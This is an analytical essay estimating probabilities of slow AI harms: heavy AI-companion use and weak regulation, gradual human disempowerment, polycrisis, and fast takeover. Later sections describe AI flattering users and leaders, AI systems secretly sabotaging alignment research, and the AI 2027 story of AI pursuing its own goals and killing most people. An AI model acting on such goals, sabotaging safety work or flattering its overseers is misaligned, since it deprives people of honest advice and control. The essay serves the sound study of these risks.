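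For the harm to change a whole society, heavy use would have to become common well beyond the young, and its effects would have to last even though many users lose interest. The losses would have to outweigh the benefits, including the benefits to people who would otherwise have nobody to talk to. The harm would probably also have to reach people who don't use companions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it could, because when someone talks to an AI companion instead of a friend, the friend loses a conversation too. If enough people do this, they suggest, the networks and trust that hold communities together could weaken, though they did not measure this effect.

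The size of this effect depends heavily on how many people withdraw. Suppose that 5% of people halve the time they spend with others, that people mix at random and meet in pairs, and that nobody replaces the company they lose. Everyone else then loses 2.5% of their time with others, which they might not notice. If 40% of people withdraw to the same extent, everyone else loses 20%.

There is little sign of such a withdrawal so far. In the median country Gallup surveyed, 93% of young people have a close friend they see in person. In Elon's sample, 11% of people who use chatbots socially would rather talk to AI than to friends or family, while 59% prefer friends or family. UA.News' *34% of young US adults used AI chatbots for mental health support* reports that, in a survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, those who had recently used chatbots for support were more likely than others to discuss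 some mental health problems with friends and family.

According to Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026), 49% of adults under 30 think chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, and 23% think the opposite. Such wariness could limit how far heavy use spreads, although people often keep using products they distrust.

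The answer therefore depends heavily on the severity threshold. For example, a forecaster using a low threshold might estimate the chances that, by 2045, at least ten million people worldwide will use AI companions heavily (95%), at least a million of them will find it hard to stop (90%), and at least a million will suffer serious harm as a result (80%). If each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold, the chance of all three is about 68%.

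If the threshold is society-wide harm, the forecaster might ask whether a fifth of adults in rich countries will spend hours a day with AI companions (40%), whether a large share of them will be unable to cut down (50%), and whether social life will suffer a lasting decline as a result (40%). Multiplying these probabilities gives 8%. Both figures cover futures in which governments restrict these products and futures in which they don't.

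## How likely is regulation to stay weak while that harm grows?

The companion scenario requires regulation to stay weak, in addition to the society-wide harm just put at 8%. Governments are acting much faster on companions than they did on cigarettes, but nearly all of the new rules protect children, and most users are adults. The probability that regulation stays weak therefore depends heavily on what "weak" means.

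### What counts as weak?

To have a definition that people can check later, we could call regulation in a country weak if, at the end of 2036, no enforced rule there changes the default design of AI companions for most of their users. Regulation would still be weak if it only required warning labels, which leave the product the same, or an optional off switch that few people use.

Regulation also stays weak if it covers only children, because Pew's figures imply that about ten times as many American adults as teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or advice. A forecaster who cares mainly about children should ask about children instead, and will probably find weak regulation less likely.

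### How long did earlier products take?

Four products that many people found hard to give up offer a rough guide. Several of the dates are judgements, especially the dates of the first strong evidence.

| Product | First strong evidence of harm | First binding rule | First rule changing the product or access to it | Measurable fall in harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cigarettes (US) | 1950, studies linking smoking to lung cancer | 1966, warning labels | 2009, national ban on most flavours | Smoking from the mid-1960s, men's lung cancer death rate from the early 1990s |
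| Prescription opioids (US) | About 2001, widespread abuse of the painkiller OxyContin | 2001, stronger warning on OxyContin's label | 2010–2014, state laws on pain clinics, then tighter national rules on prescribing hydrocodone | Prescriptions from 2012, deaths involving these drugs after 2017 |
| Online sports betting (US) | 2024, studies linking it to debt and bankruptcy | 2018 onwards, state licences | No national rule by the end of 2025 | None by the end of 2025 |
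| Social media | 2021–2022, still disputed | 2023, EU rules for the largest platforms | December 2025, Australia's age limit | None yet |

Cigarettes and opioids are the only cases in which ten years have passed since the first strong evidence of harm. A national rule on the product itself took 59 years for cigarettes. Regulation of opioids took between 9 and 13 years, depending on whether the state laws count. On a ten-year test, regulation was clearly weak for cigarettes and borderline for opioids, but two cases are far too few to estimate a percentage.

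The harm from cigarettes also declined while regulation was weak by this definition. The share of American adults who smoked dropped from about 42% in 1965 to about 21% in 2009, before the flavour ban. Taxes, advertising limits, smoke-free laws and changing attitudes reduced smoking without changing the cigarette itself. Rules restricting access to opioids cut prescriptions, but some users moved to heroin and illegal fentanyl, and total opioid deaths more than tripled between 2012 and 2022. We therefore can't tell whether the harm will continue just from knowing whether regulation is weak.

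These four products are also a biased sample, because they are remembered for the harm they did, and a product that regulators dealt with promptly is less likely to make such a list. Teenage vaping in the United States is one example. The Surgeon General called it an epidemic in December 2018, and within about 14 months the federal government had raised the minimum purchase age to 21 and restricted most flavoured cartridges. The share of high school students who vaped fell from 27.5% in 2019 to 7.8% in 2024, though the pandemic probably helped. Including cases like this would make weak regulation look less likely.

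However, the evidence against AI companions is still disputed. If strong evidence arrives only in 2032, legislators will have four years to act on it before the end of 2036. The history of the four products suggests legislators would usually need longer.

### Rules for AI companions in late 2026

California has written the most detailed American rules, which cover several of the features that seem to hold people's attention. Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that a company that lets children use a companion chatbot must by default turn off push notifications and, with some exceptions from age 16, the chatbot's memory of past conversations. It must also limit children to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The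 National Law Review's *NO MORE ENDLESS SCROLLING?* adds that companies must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from encouraging emotional dependence or flattering children excessively.

Nobody was enforcing these duties in November 2026. According to the National Law Review, the duty to check ages starts on 1 January 2027, while FIRE's *California’s new chatbot law has a free speech problem* gives 1 July 2027 as the start date for the law's main requirements. An earlier California law on companion chatbots already applies but requires much less of companies.

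Adam's Law could affect adults indirectly, because companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. A company that didn't check ages would have to limit adults to two hours a day too, at least until it learned they were adults. Most companies will probably check, because heavy users bring in money and adults who pass the check can use the product without those protections.

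New York's law has been in force since November 2025 and covers adults. It requires AI companions to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human, and companies must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. But a reminder is closer to a warning label than a design change, and the law doesn't limit the tactics that keep people talking.

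China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The December 2025 draft from its internet regulator went further to protect adults than either American law. It required providers to prompt users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to intervene when users showed signs of dependence, and it barred them from designing services to replace human contact. If the regulator enforces duties like these against the big providers, regulation in China will not count as weak.

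The European Union has two proposals, neither of which is law yet. The KIDS Act, which the European Commission presented on 17 September 2026, would require measures to prevent children from becoming emotionally dependent on AI companions and chatbots. The National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act* puts the maximum penalty at 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The other proposal, the Digital Fairness Act of 11 November, would cover adults. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, reports that the Act recognises autoplay, endless scrolling and certain AI interactions as features that can encourage compulsive use. Its main remedy is to let users switch such features off. The Commission had considered requiring companies to turn them off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the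 campaign group European Digital Rights, compares the off switch to cookie banners, which leave the work to users.

Under the definition above, the Digital Fairness Act would end weak regulation in the EU if it required the features to be off by default. Requiring only an off switch probably wouldn't be enough, because most people leave settings alone. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that the Social Democrats in the European Parliament want the stronger version. The Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the rules would apply only 12 months after the law enters into force.

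### From a law to a changed product

Social media laws are a few years older, and they show how long enforcement can take. In 2024, the European Commission began investigating TikTok under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that features such as infinite scroll broke the law. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false". According to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026), the Commission told Meta in July to change the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram, and in November it objected to TikTok's recommendation algorithm. *TikTok, în vizorul Comisiei Europene pentru afectarea sănătății mintale a utilizatorilor* reports that by 6 November the investigation had led to accusations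 but no fines.

The threat of a fine can still change a product. In 2025 the Commission accused TikTok of breaking transparency rules, and the company avoided a fine by altering its app. But transparency costs a platform little, and changing the feed would cost more. An EU official admitted that the November finding targets TikTok's engagement-based business model.

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has forbidden under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms. eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, found that the share of under-16s with an account had fallen from 52.4% to 42.1% after three months. The share who used social media, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Most of those who had accounts before the law kept them or opened new ones, mainly because the platforms' age checks didn't work well.

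To win penalties in court, eSafety must prove that a platform failed to take "reasonable steps", which requires evidence of what the company could have done and at what cost. In October 2026 the communications minister said she expected court action against five platforms. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*, the government has doubled the maximum fine to A$109.2 million and given eSafety power to demand documents and question employees. So when the rule worked poorly, the government's first response was to strengthen it. Three months is too short to judge the result, and the figures don't show whether children are better off.

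American courts have moved about as fast as legislators. In 2023, states sued Meta over features that they said addicted children. The trial began in August 2026, and Meta settled within days. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) lists the main terms: a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block between midnight and 6 a.m. that only a parent can lift, and an independent auditor. The settlement covers the claims of 47 states but still needs a judge's approval.

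Meta would pay up to $17 billion over ten years. That averages $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion (The Korea Times, *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026), so the limits on use may matter more to the company than the money. New Mexico pursued its own case and won $375 million in penalties, a $567 million fund and limits on how minors use Meta's apps (The New Republic, *Meta Caves With $17 Billion Settlement in Social Media Addiction Case*). TikTok avoided a trial in Alabama in September by agreeing to pay at least $100 million and restrict teenagers' use.

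Families have also sued over chatbots and suicide. Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, whose parents allege that ChatGPT coached him in planning and taking his own life. In an earlier case, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's death. A federal judge allowed the case to proceed in May 2025. That November, the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats, although no new law required it to, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle.

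A settlement leaves open whether the American constitution protects what chatbots write. FIRE, a free-speech group, argues that the constitution does, citing the Supreme Court's 2011 decision to strike down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. It also objects that nobody can say exactly how much flattery is "excessive". If courts agree, they could strike down parts of Adam's Law before it has changed much. Limits on time and notifications may be easier to defend, because they don't depend on what the chatbot says, although FIRE criticises those limits too.

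### Does the spread of companions bring rules or resistance?

To judge this scenario, we need the probability that regulation stays weak if heavy use is common and many people struggle to stop. That probability can be higher or lower than the probability of weak regulation in general, as in the invented example of addictive products and weak regulation.

Recent events suggest that visible harm leads to rules. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* reports that American states passed more than two dozen child-safety laws on social media and AI in 2026. Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots* says few technologies have faced regulation so soon after their release. Even OpenAI, the largest chatbot company, supported Adam's Law, perhaps because it judged the law sensible or preferred it to something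 stricter.

As AI companions spread, their makers also have more money to fight regulation. Mondaq describes years of intense lobbying by technology companies in California, and concern for business models helped weaken the EU's proposal for adults. Users can resist too, as they did when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. If a fifth of adults spent hours a day with AI companions, politicians trying to restrict them would face tens of millions of voters who liked the product. In the 1960s, when about two in five American adults smoked, Congress began by requiring a warning label on cigarette packs.

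Competition adds to the resistance, because a company that makes its product less absorbing may lose users to rivals. Meta's settlement addresses this by making the last 30% of its payment depend on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures and paying the same amount between them. The two-hour limit for minors also falls to one hour if YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar steps. A rule that binds every company might therefore meet less opposition than a demand on one of them, although a single holdout could keep the limits loose for everyone.

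A teenager's suicide is more likely to provoke a law than a gradual fall in the time that adults spend with friends, because it has a date, a grieving family and sometimes a chat log that lawyers can show to a jury. The spread of AI companions therefore probably makes weak regulation less likely for children. The society-wide scenario, however, depends on the gradual kind of harm. For adults, the pressure to regulate and the resistance to it may roughly cancel out, or the resistance could prove stronger.

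A reasonable middle estimate is perhaps a 50% chance that regulation stays weak for adults. The history of cigarettes and opioids would support a higher figure, while vaping and the laws of 2026 support a lower one. Someone could defend 30% if they expect legislators to extend children's protections to adults, as smoke-free laws eventually covered nearly everyone. An estimate of 75% is also defensible for someone who expects age checks to split the market into a restricted product for children and an unrestricted one for adults.

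### Weak in one country, strong in another

A single figure leaves out differences between countries. Suppose the probability that regulation stays weak is 70% in the United States, 40% in the European Union and 20% in China. If the three outcomes were independent, the probability that regulation stays weak in at least one of them would be 1 − 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 86%, and the probability that it stays weak in all three would be 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.2, or about 6%.

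The three outcomes are unlikely to be independent. Legislators copy one another, and a company may find it cheaper to sell one design everywhere than to maintain several. These links raise the probability that regulation stays weak in all three jurisdictions, though it can't exceed the 20% for China alone. They also raise the probability that all three become strict, so the probability that at least one stays weak falls below 86%, though never below the 70% for the United States alone.

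People can also get around strict rules. Australian children kept using social media under a national age limit, and adults in a strict country could turn to AI companions from abroad. Forecasters of harm should therefore consider which products people use as well as which laws their country has passed.

### A combined estimate

The last step of the 8% estimate was a 40% chance that social life suffers a lasting decline once heavy use is common and hard to stop. Adding weak regulation to the scenario means splitting that figure into two cases. Suppose the chance of a lasting decline is 50% if regulation stays weak and 30% if it doesn't. If the two cases are equally likely, the average is still 40%.

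The inputs below are illustrative. "Weak" now refers to the rules that cover most of these users in rich countries. The last column shows how the middle result changes when one input moves from low to high and the others stay at their middle values.

| Condition, assuming the earlier ones | Low | Middle | High | Range of the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fifth of adults in rich countries spend hours a day with AI companions by 2045 | 20% | 40% | 60% | 2.5% to 7.5% |
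| A large share of them cannot cut down | 30% | 50% | 70% | 3% to 7% |
| Regulation stays weak | 30% | 50% | 75% | 3% to 7.5% |
| Social life suffers a lasting decline | 10% | 50% | 75% | 1% to 7.5% |
| All four | 0.2% | 5% | 24% | |

The last condition affects the total most, because its high value is 7.5 times its low one. The range is wide because the trials and surveys disagree about whether companions harm people at all, so better evidence on that question would improve the forecast more than a better guess about legislators. Reaching the extreme totals of 0.2% or 24% requires being too optimistic, or too pessimistic, about all four conditions at once.

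The 5% covers only futures in which regulation stays weak. The other 3% of the original 8% comes from futures in which strong rules exist and social life declines anyway. If regulation were certain to stay weak, the total would rise to 10%, and if it were certain to be strong, the total would fall to 6%. This difference probably understates how useful regulation is, because the calculation takes heavy use and difficulty in stopping as given, and rules that limited attention-holding features would make both less likely. Someone who thinks strong rules would work better could lower the 30% to 10%, which would reduce the total under strong rules to 2%.

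The estimates fall much further if the scenario has to be worldwide and permanent. Suppose that, if all four conditions hold in rich countries, there is a 20% chance that the same decline occurs in most of the rest of the world, including China and India, where governments may set very different rules. Suppose there is then a 10% chance that nobody ever reverses it. The middle estimate becomes 5% × 20% × 10%, or 0.1%. The low estimate, using 5% and 2% for these two chances, is about 0.0002%. The high estimate, using 40% and 30%, is about 2.8%.

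Permanence deserves a low probability because people have many chances to correct this kind of harm. Governments can strengthen weak regulation between 2036 and 2050, and children who watched their parents spend their evenings with a chatbot may want something else. Only about 11% of American adults now smoke, although cigarettes are addictive and their makers spent decades fighting restrictions. The damage would be permanent only if every later generation failed to respond or lost the power to do so, and addictive products alone don't take that power away.

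## What has to hold for humans to lose influence to AI gradually?

A society harmed by addictive products still has voters, workers and courts that can undo the damage later. Gradual disempowerment would remove those means of correction. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen even if every AI system did what its operators asked. As companies and governments came to need people less, they would gradually serve people less well.

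### Why institutions need people

People deliberately steer the economy, culture and the state when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. These systems also serve people fairly well because they can't run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

In the United States, workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people. Businesses cater to ordinary customers because those customers have wages to spend.

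Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues use states that live largely on oil revenue to show what happens when governments need their citizens less. These governments can do without their citizens' taxes and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. The evidence is suggestive, but Norway has remained a democracy through half a century of oil wealth, probably because its institutions were strong before the oil came.

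Ideas and customs also depend on people to survive. A movement that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which has limited how harmful a lasting ideology can be.

### What changes when AI does the work

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI eventually to compete with people in nearly every kind of mental work. A company whose managers approved each decision would then lose business to a rival that let AI decide within seconds. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make human workers even less competitive.

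In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, described a possibly long early period in which goods get cheaper and people live comfortably while the machine economy keeps growing. He expects the danger to come later, when land or energy becomes scarce. The acre that supports one family could instead power computers running millions of AI minds, and the family's way of life might come to seem selfishly wasteful.

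The state would change as well. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages, and automated police would not refuse orders out of conscience. Duvenaud adds that people without jobs would depend on state payments and have plenty of time to campaign for more. He thinks governments would no longer tolerate the protests they tolerate now if 30% or 40% of the population could spend all day blocking roads. When Wiblin pointed out that more free time would also make people more powerful activists, Duvenaud replied that this is why governments would crack down.

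In culture, AI could write, select and spread ideas without human help, so a harmful ideology would no longer need healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes became a volatile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and this material entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then play Sydney after a few lines of prompting. But companies now usually correct for this by adjusting their products.

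### How losses spread

Governments may restrain companies, and voters may restrain governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence among the three can also do harm. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits to shape both the law and public attitudes.

A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can afford food again, but they rely on the government for that income, and it no longer needs their taxes. If it later turns against them, they can't threaten to stop working.

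In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson asks why the economy, culture and the state wouldn't keep one another working for people. They serve people fairly well today, and connections that spread bad changes could equally spread good ones. He reads *Gradual Disempowerment* as saying that people lose their economic power first and their influence over culture and the state afterwards, so doubts about the economic step also weaken the case for the later steps. A co-author replied that the most worrying version starts instead with the spread of the belief that people should hand power to AI as fast as possible. Davidson agreed that such a belief could spread before people became poor.

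Complete disempowerment requires people to lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, since people who still controlled the state could use it to win back the others. Its probability depends heavily on how strongly these losses are linked. If, to use invented numbers, each loss has a probability of 40% and the three are independent, the chance of all three is about 6%. But if losing the economy raises the chance of losing the state to 80%, and losing both raises the chance of losing culture to 90%, the chance of all three is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 29%.

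### The assumptions

For gradual disempowerment to become a permanent catastrophe, all of these have to be true:

1. AI does nearly all work better or more cheaply than people.
2. Companies, governments and individuals let AI replace people, including in making decisions.
3. Institutions that no longer need people serve them much worse, even if people still own property and vote.
4. No corrective response succeeds, whether it is a law, a protest movement or an agreement between countries.
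5. Nobody can reverse the loss later.

Some of the reasons for expecting these things can hold without the others. Companies might adopt AI because it is cheaper, armies because their rivals have it, and lonely people because it is patient and affectionate. A critic who shows that companies would keep humans in charge still has to address the pressure on armies.

The last two assumptions are closely related. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst regimes of the past relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. If AI did the work and staffed the army, that limit would disappear. So if every early response has failed, later recovery is probably much less likely than history suggests.

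If AI replaced most workers but a later government restored people's influence, people could still live through a terrible few decades. That would be a serious slow harm, but below the severity threshold Kulveit and colleagues have in mind.

### Collapse and polycrisis

Two other slow scenarios also end in catastrophe without requiring AI to outcompete people nearly everywhere. One is Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm", which, as Jedlička summarises it, combines manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and lost trust, economic upheaval, and violations of rights. Together these leave society so fragile that even a modest shock could spread from one system to the next and cause the final collapse.

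Bales divides his polycrisis scenario into three claims: AI causes several distinct harms, they interact so that their combined damage is much worse than the sum of what each would do alone, and the combined damage is bad enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. For example, a cyberattack that closes hospitals would do more damage if disinformation had already persuaded people to ignore official advice.

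All three of Bales's claims have to hold, but the individual harms are partly interchangeable. Suppose there are five possible harms, each with an independent 50% chance of becoming severe. The chance that all five become severe is about 3%, but the chance that at least three do is 50%.

The shock in Kasirzadeh's scenario could be a war, a pandemic or a financial crash. If a large enough shock has a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one in thirty years is about 45%, so it is fairly easy to find a trigger. It is harder to explain why society would fail to recover between one setback and the next, and why it would never rebuild after a collapse.

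| | Gradual disempowerment | Kasirzadeh's collapse | Bales's polycrisis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What must hold together | AI replaces people, institutions stop serving them, and correction fails for good | Harms build up faster than society repairs itself, a shock comes, and recovery fails | Several harms occur, make one another much worse, and reach catastrophe |
| Where one of several things is enough | Reasons for adopting AI | Which harms build up, and which shock comes | Which harms occur |
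| Must AI outcompete people nearly everywhere? | Yes | No | No |
| How it ends | A working economy that people cannot influence | Collapse | Any existential catastrophe |

These scenarios can overlap or hinder each other. Bales assumes that people and human institutions hold power in the coming decades, whereas gradual disempowerment ends with people losing it. A polycrisis could come first and leave governments too weak to resist further automation. But a collapse that destroyed power grids and chip factories would probably interrupt AI's replacement of people.

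Adding the three probabilities would therefore count some futures twice. All three scenarios also require that people fail to correct the damage, so good evidence that societies can correct harms from AI would lower all three probabilities.

### Jedlička's missing feedback

Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios extend technical and economic trends while assuming that people's attitudes stay much as they are. He argues that people respond to what they believe is happening as well as to what is happening. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, the expectation that AI will take people's jobs could lead to strikes, bans or new political parties before AI can do those jobs.

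Jedlička calls this kind of upheaval a "social singularity", a break in how society behaves. People bring it about because they expect a technological singularity, which would be a threshold in the development of AI itself.

Competing views of AI can turn into organised movements and provoke opponents. Countries with different political systems may adopt AI at different speeds and in different ways. The future could therefore branch, reverse or change suddenly, rather than follow the steady loss of human influence that the gradual scenarios describe. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

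This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline that is much the same everywhere, but a weaker reason to think disempowerment is improbable, because several of the processes Jedlička describes could also speed it up. People who believe AI control is inevitable may stop resisting it. Emotional attachment is another of his mechanisms, and people who love an AI companion may campaign for it, as some users did for GPT-4o. Conflict can also accelerate a technology. In Jedlička's example, the Manhattan Project's success in building the first atomic bombs led governments to spend far more on military science.

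He also overstates the omission. Kulveit and colleagues describe how societies slowly develop "cultural antibodies" against dangers such as spam and online radicalisation, and how the threat of revolution restrains governments. They argue that AI would change culture too fast for these antibodies to develop and would make the threat of revolution ineffective. To show that their scenario is improbable, a critic has to explain both why people would resist and why their resistance would be strong enough. The record of regulation supports both sides, since governments have acted quickly on AI companions, but mainly to protect children.

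It is also hard to tell how much protection differences between countries would provide. A country that kept its people influential could be a refuge and an example to others, and disempowerment would be worldwide and permanent only if every such country eventually failed to keep its people influential. But Kulveit and colleagues expect that a country relying on people for defence and production would fall behind its rivals. A lasting exception would therefore have to be strong enough to defend itself or safe from attack for some other reason.

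### Would some people stay in charge?

Davidson accepts that people may no longer earn wages, but points out that someone would still own the companies, data centres and land, and that AI could invest the owners' money for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition between easily copied systems might push those wages down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax those wages. He therefore expects wealth and power to become extremely concentrated among a few people rather than pass to AI.

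Davidson guesses that extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is about ten times as likely as all humans losing power despite AI being aligned. Rule by a few owners might feel much like rule by machines to someone with neither money nor influence. But a forecaster has to decide whether rule by a few owners counts as humans losing influence to AI, because including it would make that scenario considerably more probable.

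In the discussion of Davidson's notes, Jan Kulveit answered that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Davidson replied that this is already true. Another participant, answering on Kulveit's behalf, pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Everyone would be in the pensioner's position if nobody could earn wages.

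They also disagree about culture. Davidson argues that people with money would decide which films, ideas and AI companions succeed, and that others would copy those who visibly flourished. Kulveit thinks this underestimates how much culture shapes what people want. His example is anonymous accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money, that influence right-wing American politics and even Elon Musk's opinions. Davidson answers that people would own the AI systems that produce culture. Some people would then still control culture, though perhaps not the people whose opinions it shapes.

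Davidson asks how the leaders of a few powerful countries and companies could lose control. Kulveit doubts that they have as much control as Davidson supposes. The British government still acts in the king's name, but the king has little say. A president or chief executive may also serve an organisation more than command it. Kulveit expects institutions to align their AI with their own interests rather than with those of the person nominally in charge. An AI that obeyed the president personally would avoid this, but it would make the president something like a dictator, and Kulveit expects citizens and the rest of the state to fight it.

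One commenter objected that the example of the monarchy fits a violent takeover better. Charles I was beheaded, parliament's supporters drove out James II, and later kings gave up power partly because they had seen what happened to others. Duvenaud's example of the English landowners is closer to a gradual loss of influence. They had land and political connections but mostly missed out on the wealth created by the Industrial Revolution. The new factories largely belonged to other people, whereas the owners Davidson has in mind would own the AI companies themselves, so they would start from a much stronger position.

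### Would people see it coming?

A takeover or coup might be over before anyone could respond. Davidson argues that gradual disempowerment would give people years to study the problem as it developed, with advanced AI to help them understand and solve it. If everyone faced absolute disempowerment, nearly everyone would also have a strong reason to act.

Davidson also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. Suppose companies set millions of AI systems to work on making AI more faithful to people's wishes. If those systems are already fairly well aligned, they should make progress, and their successors should make more. If they secretly sabotage the work, the danger is the familiar risk of AI takeover. The systems might also neither help much nor sabotage anything, but he thinks people would probably notice.

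The co-author who worried about the spread of pro-AI beliefs replied that people can recognise a danger and still fail to avoid it. A leader might agree to let an AI take over after a century in return for wealth and power until then. Once some leaders accept such a deal, the rest may have to follow or lose their influence sooner. Parties who would all gain from an agreement can also fail to reach one because they can't agree how to divide the gains. The same co-author expected the most faithful AI to perform worse than its rivals, so competition would favour systems that people should trust less.

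Davidson then tried to build the most convincing version of the scenario himself. In his account, customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers, so companies sell it. The companies' own leaders come to trust it, and critics' warnings sound like personal attacks. The people who hear how much influence they are losing are then too few to change course. OpenAI's short-lived update to GPT-4o showed how commercial feedback can make AI more flattering.

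He found this version more convincing than he had expected, but still didn't consider it a major threat. Companies have to make AI truthful about things their customers can check, and he thinks this honesty might well carry over to other subjects. People at AI companies would also have strong reasons to want truthful advice for themselves. The weak point of this argument is that people would most need honest advice about the next fifty years, and nobody can easily check a forecast that far ahead.

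### What Duvenaud's estimate covers

Duvenaud told Wiblin that, in his personal judgement, the probability of "doom" by 2100 is 70% to 80%. By doom he means that almost everything he values has been destroyed, even if humans still exist in some form, for example as poor digital copies that nobody ever runs. He also counts as doom a future in which competition replaces humanity with AI beings that are fairly interesting.

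If he regarded a world of flourishing, competing AI beings as good, his estimate of the probability of doom would be only 5% to 10%. He would then worry about a stable world power with mostly wrong values. Both estimates rest on the same forecast and differ only in what he counts as doom. Someone who thinks AI beings could have valuable lives might therefore agree with his forecast but reject his estimate of 70% to 80%.

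Matthew Barnett, commenting on a forum post of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, points out that the aristocracy lost influence through the Industrial Revolution and that people generally don't consider this bad. He suggests that a gradual, peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. The comparison supports him only if the AI systems that gain power have interests that matter morally, as the people who gained from the aristocracy's decline did.

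Duvenaud's figure also combines gradual and sudden loss of control. When Wiblin asked him to divide it between the two, he gave a single number. In the future he considers most likely, gradual disempowerment begins but is cut short by an alignment failure or a much faster takeover.

### Where the disagreement lies

Most of the disagreement is over the assumption that no corrective response succeeds. Davidson expects people in power, advised by truthful AI, to protect at least their own position. Jedlička expects society to push back before the process has gone far. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to defeat both efforts. Their arguments about property, kings and presidents largely concern whether people who still have formal power could use it in time.

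An example with invented numbers shows how much the scenario's probability depends on whether people's responses fail. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI does nearly all work better or more cheaply than people by 2100. If it does, there is an 80% chance that institutions let it replace people, and if they do, a 70% chance that they then serve people much worse unless someone intervenes. If every response fails, there is a 50% chance that the loss is permanent. A forecaster who puts the chance of every response failing at 10% gets about 2% for the whole scenario, and one who puts it at 60% gets about 12%.

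The quality of AI advice could account for much of that gap. Even with reliable warnings, leaders would still have to agree on what to do. If their AI told them what they wanted to hear, they might not try to agree until they had lost the power to act. A forecaster who considers the 10% and 60% cases equally likely would put the chance that responses fail at 35% and the probability of the scenario at about 7%.

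## Do fast catastrophe scenarios need fewer assumptions?

A sudden AI takeover doesn't require society to go on failing for decades, so it can look like the simpler story. But it requires something that gradual disempowerment can do without, which is AI that works against the people running it. A fast takeover needs at least these four things:

1. Within a few years, AI becomes far better than people at the things that bring power, such as research, hacking, persuasion and planning.
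2. Some of these systems have goals that conflict with ours, and act on them.
3. They have the means to overpower anyone who tries to stop them, or can get those means.
4. People respond too late or too weakly.

Carlsmith's six premises overlap considerably with these assumptions. The fast scenario needs four assumptions and gradual disempowerment needs five, but the difference means little because anyone could split the first assumption into three.

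The links between the assumptions matter more. Rapid gains make it easier for AI to overpower people and also leave people less time to react. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid gains a 50% chance, conflicting goals 30% given those gains, sufficient means 60% given both, and a failed response 70% given all three. The product is 6.3%. Someone who estimated the last two without assuming rapid gains, and so pictured fairly modest AI, might give them 30% and 40% and get 1.8%.

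### AI 2027 as a worked case

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a story of such a takeover. AI speeds up research at a fictional company called OpenBrain. China steals the company's best model in early 2027, which tightens the race between the two countries. OpenBrain's systems take over coding and then research, and within about a year they are much better than the best humans at every mental task. The systems have also developed their own goals, and staff see signs that the systems are sabotaging safety research. After an employee resigns and leaks a memo about this, a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down.

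In the ending the authors considered more likely, the committee votes to carry on. The AI designs successors that share its goals, and companies and the government adopt them because they are capable. Robots build more robots. By 2030 people still formally approve decisions but have little real power, and the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer way of building AI, which works.

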